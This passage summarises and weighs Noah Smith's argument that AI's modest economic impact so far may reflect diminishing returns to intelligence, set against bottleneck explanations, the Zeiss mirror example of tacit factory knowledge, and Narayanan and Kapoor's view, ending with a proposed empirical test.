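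On Noahpinion, Smith argues that machines are already smarter than people in many ways, yet daily life is much the same. Employment hasn't fallen sharply, and productivity growth has been respectable but not remarkable. This is what one would expect if intelligence has diminishing returns.

Several other explanations predict the same thing. Mathematical research is a tiny part of the economy. If AI did all the work behind 2% of the economy's costs for free, output would rise by only about 2% at first, however superhuman the AI was. Much other work is physical, and AI can't do it without robots. Smith quotes Ruxandra Teslo, who blames governance and other bottlenecks that delay the use of a good idea no matter who had it.

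Smith expects large gains even if AI never becomes much more intelligent than people, partly because companies can run many copies of it. AI might also collect knowledge that no single employee has. The German company Zeiss makes mirrors so smooth that if one were the size of Germany, its largest bump would be a millimetre high. Smith says nobody can write down how Zeiss does it, because the method consists of countless small tricks that different workers know. A system that watched all of them through cameras and sensors could help other factories catch up. But someone would first have to install the sensors, run the trials and rebuild the production lines, which would take years.

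The contrast between mathematics and the wider economy fits these explanations well. Proofs need little besides thought and computing power, and mathematical output rose within months. But the contrast also fits Narayanan and Kapoor's view that only a few tasks have much room above the best humans. To test which account is right, researchers would need to compare AI with the best people on decisions with measurable results, such as which drug candidates to test, in companies that have already removed the other bottlenecks.
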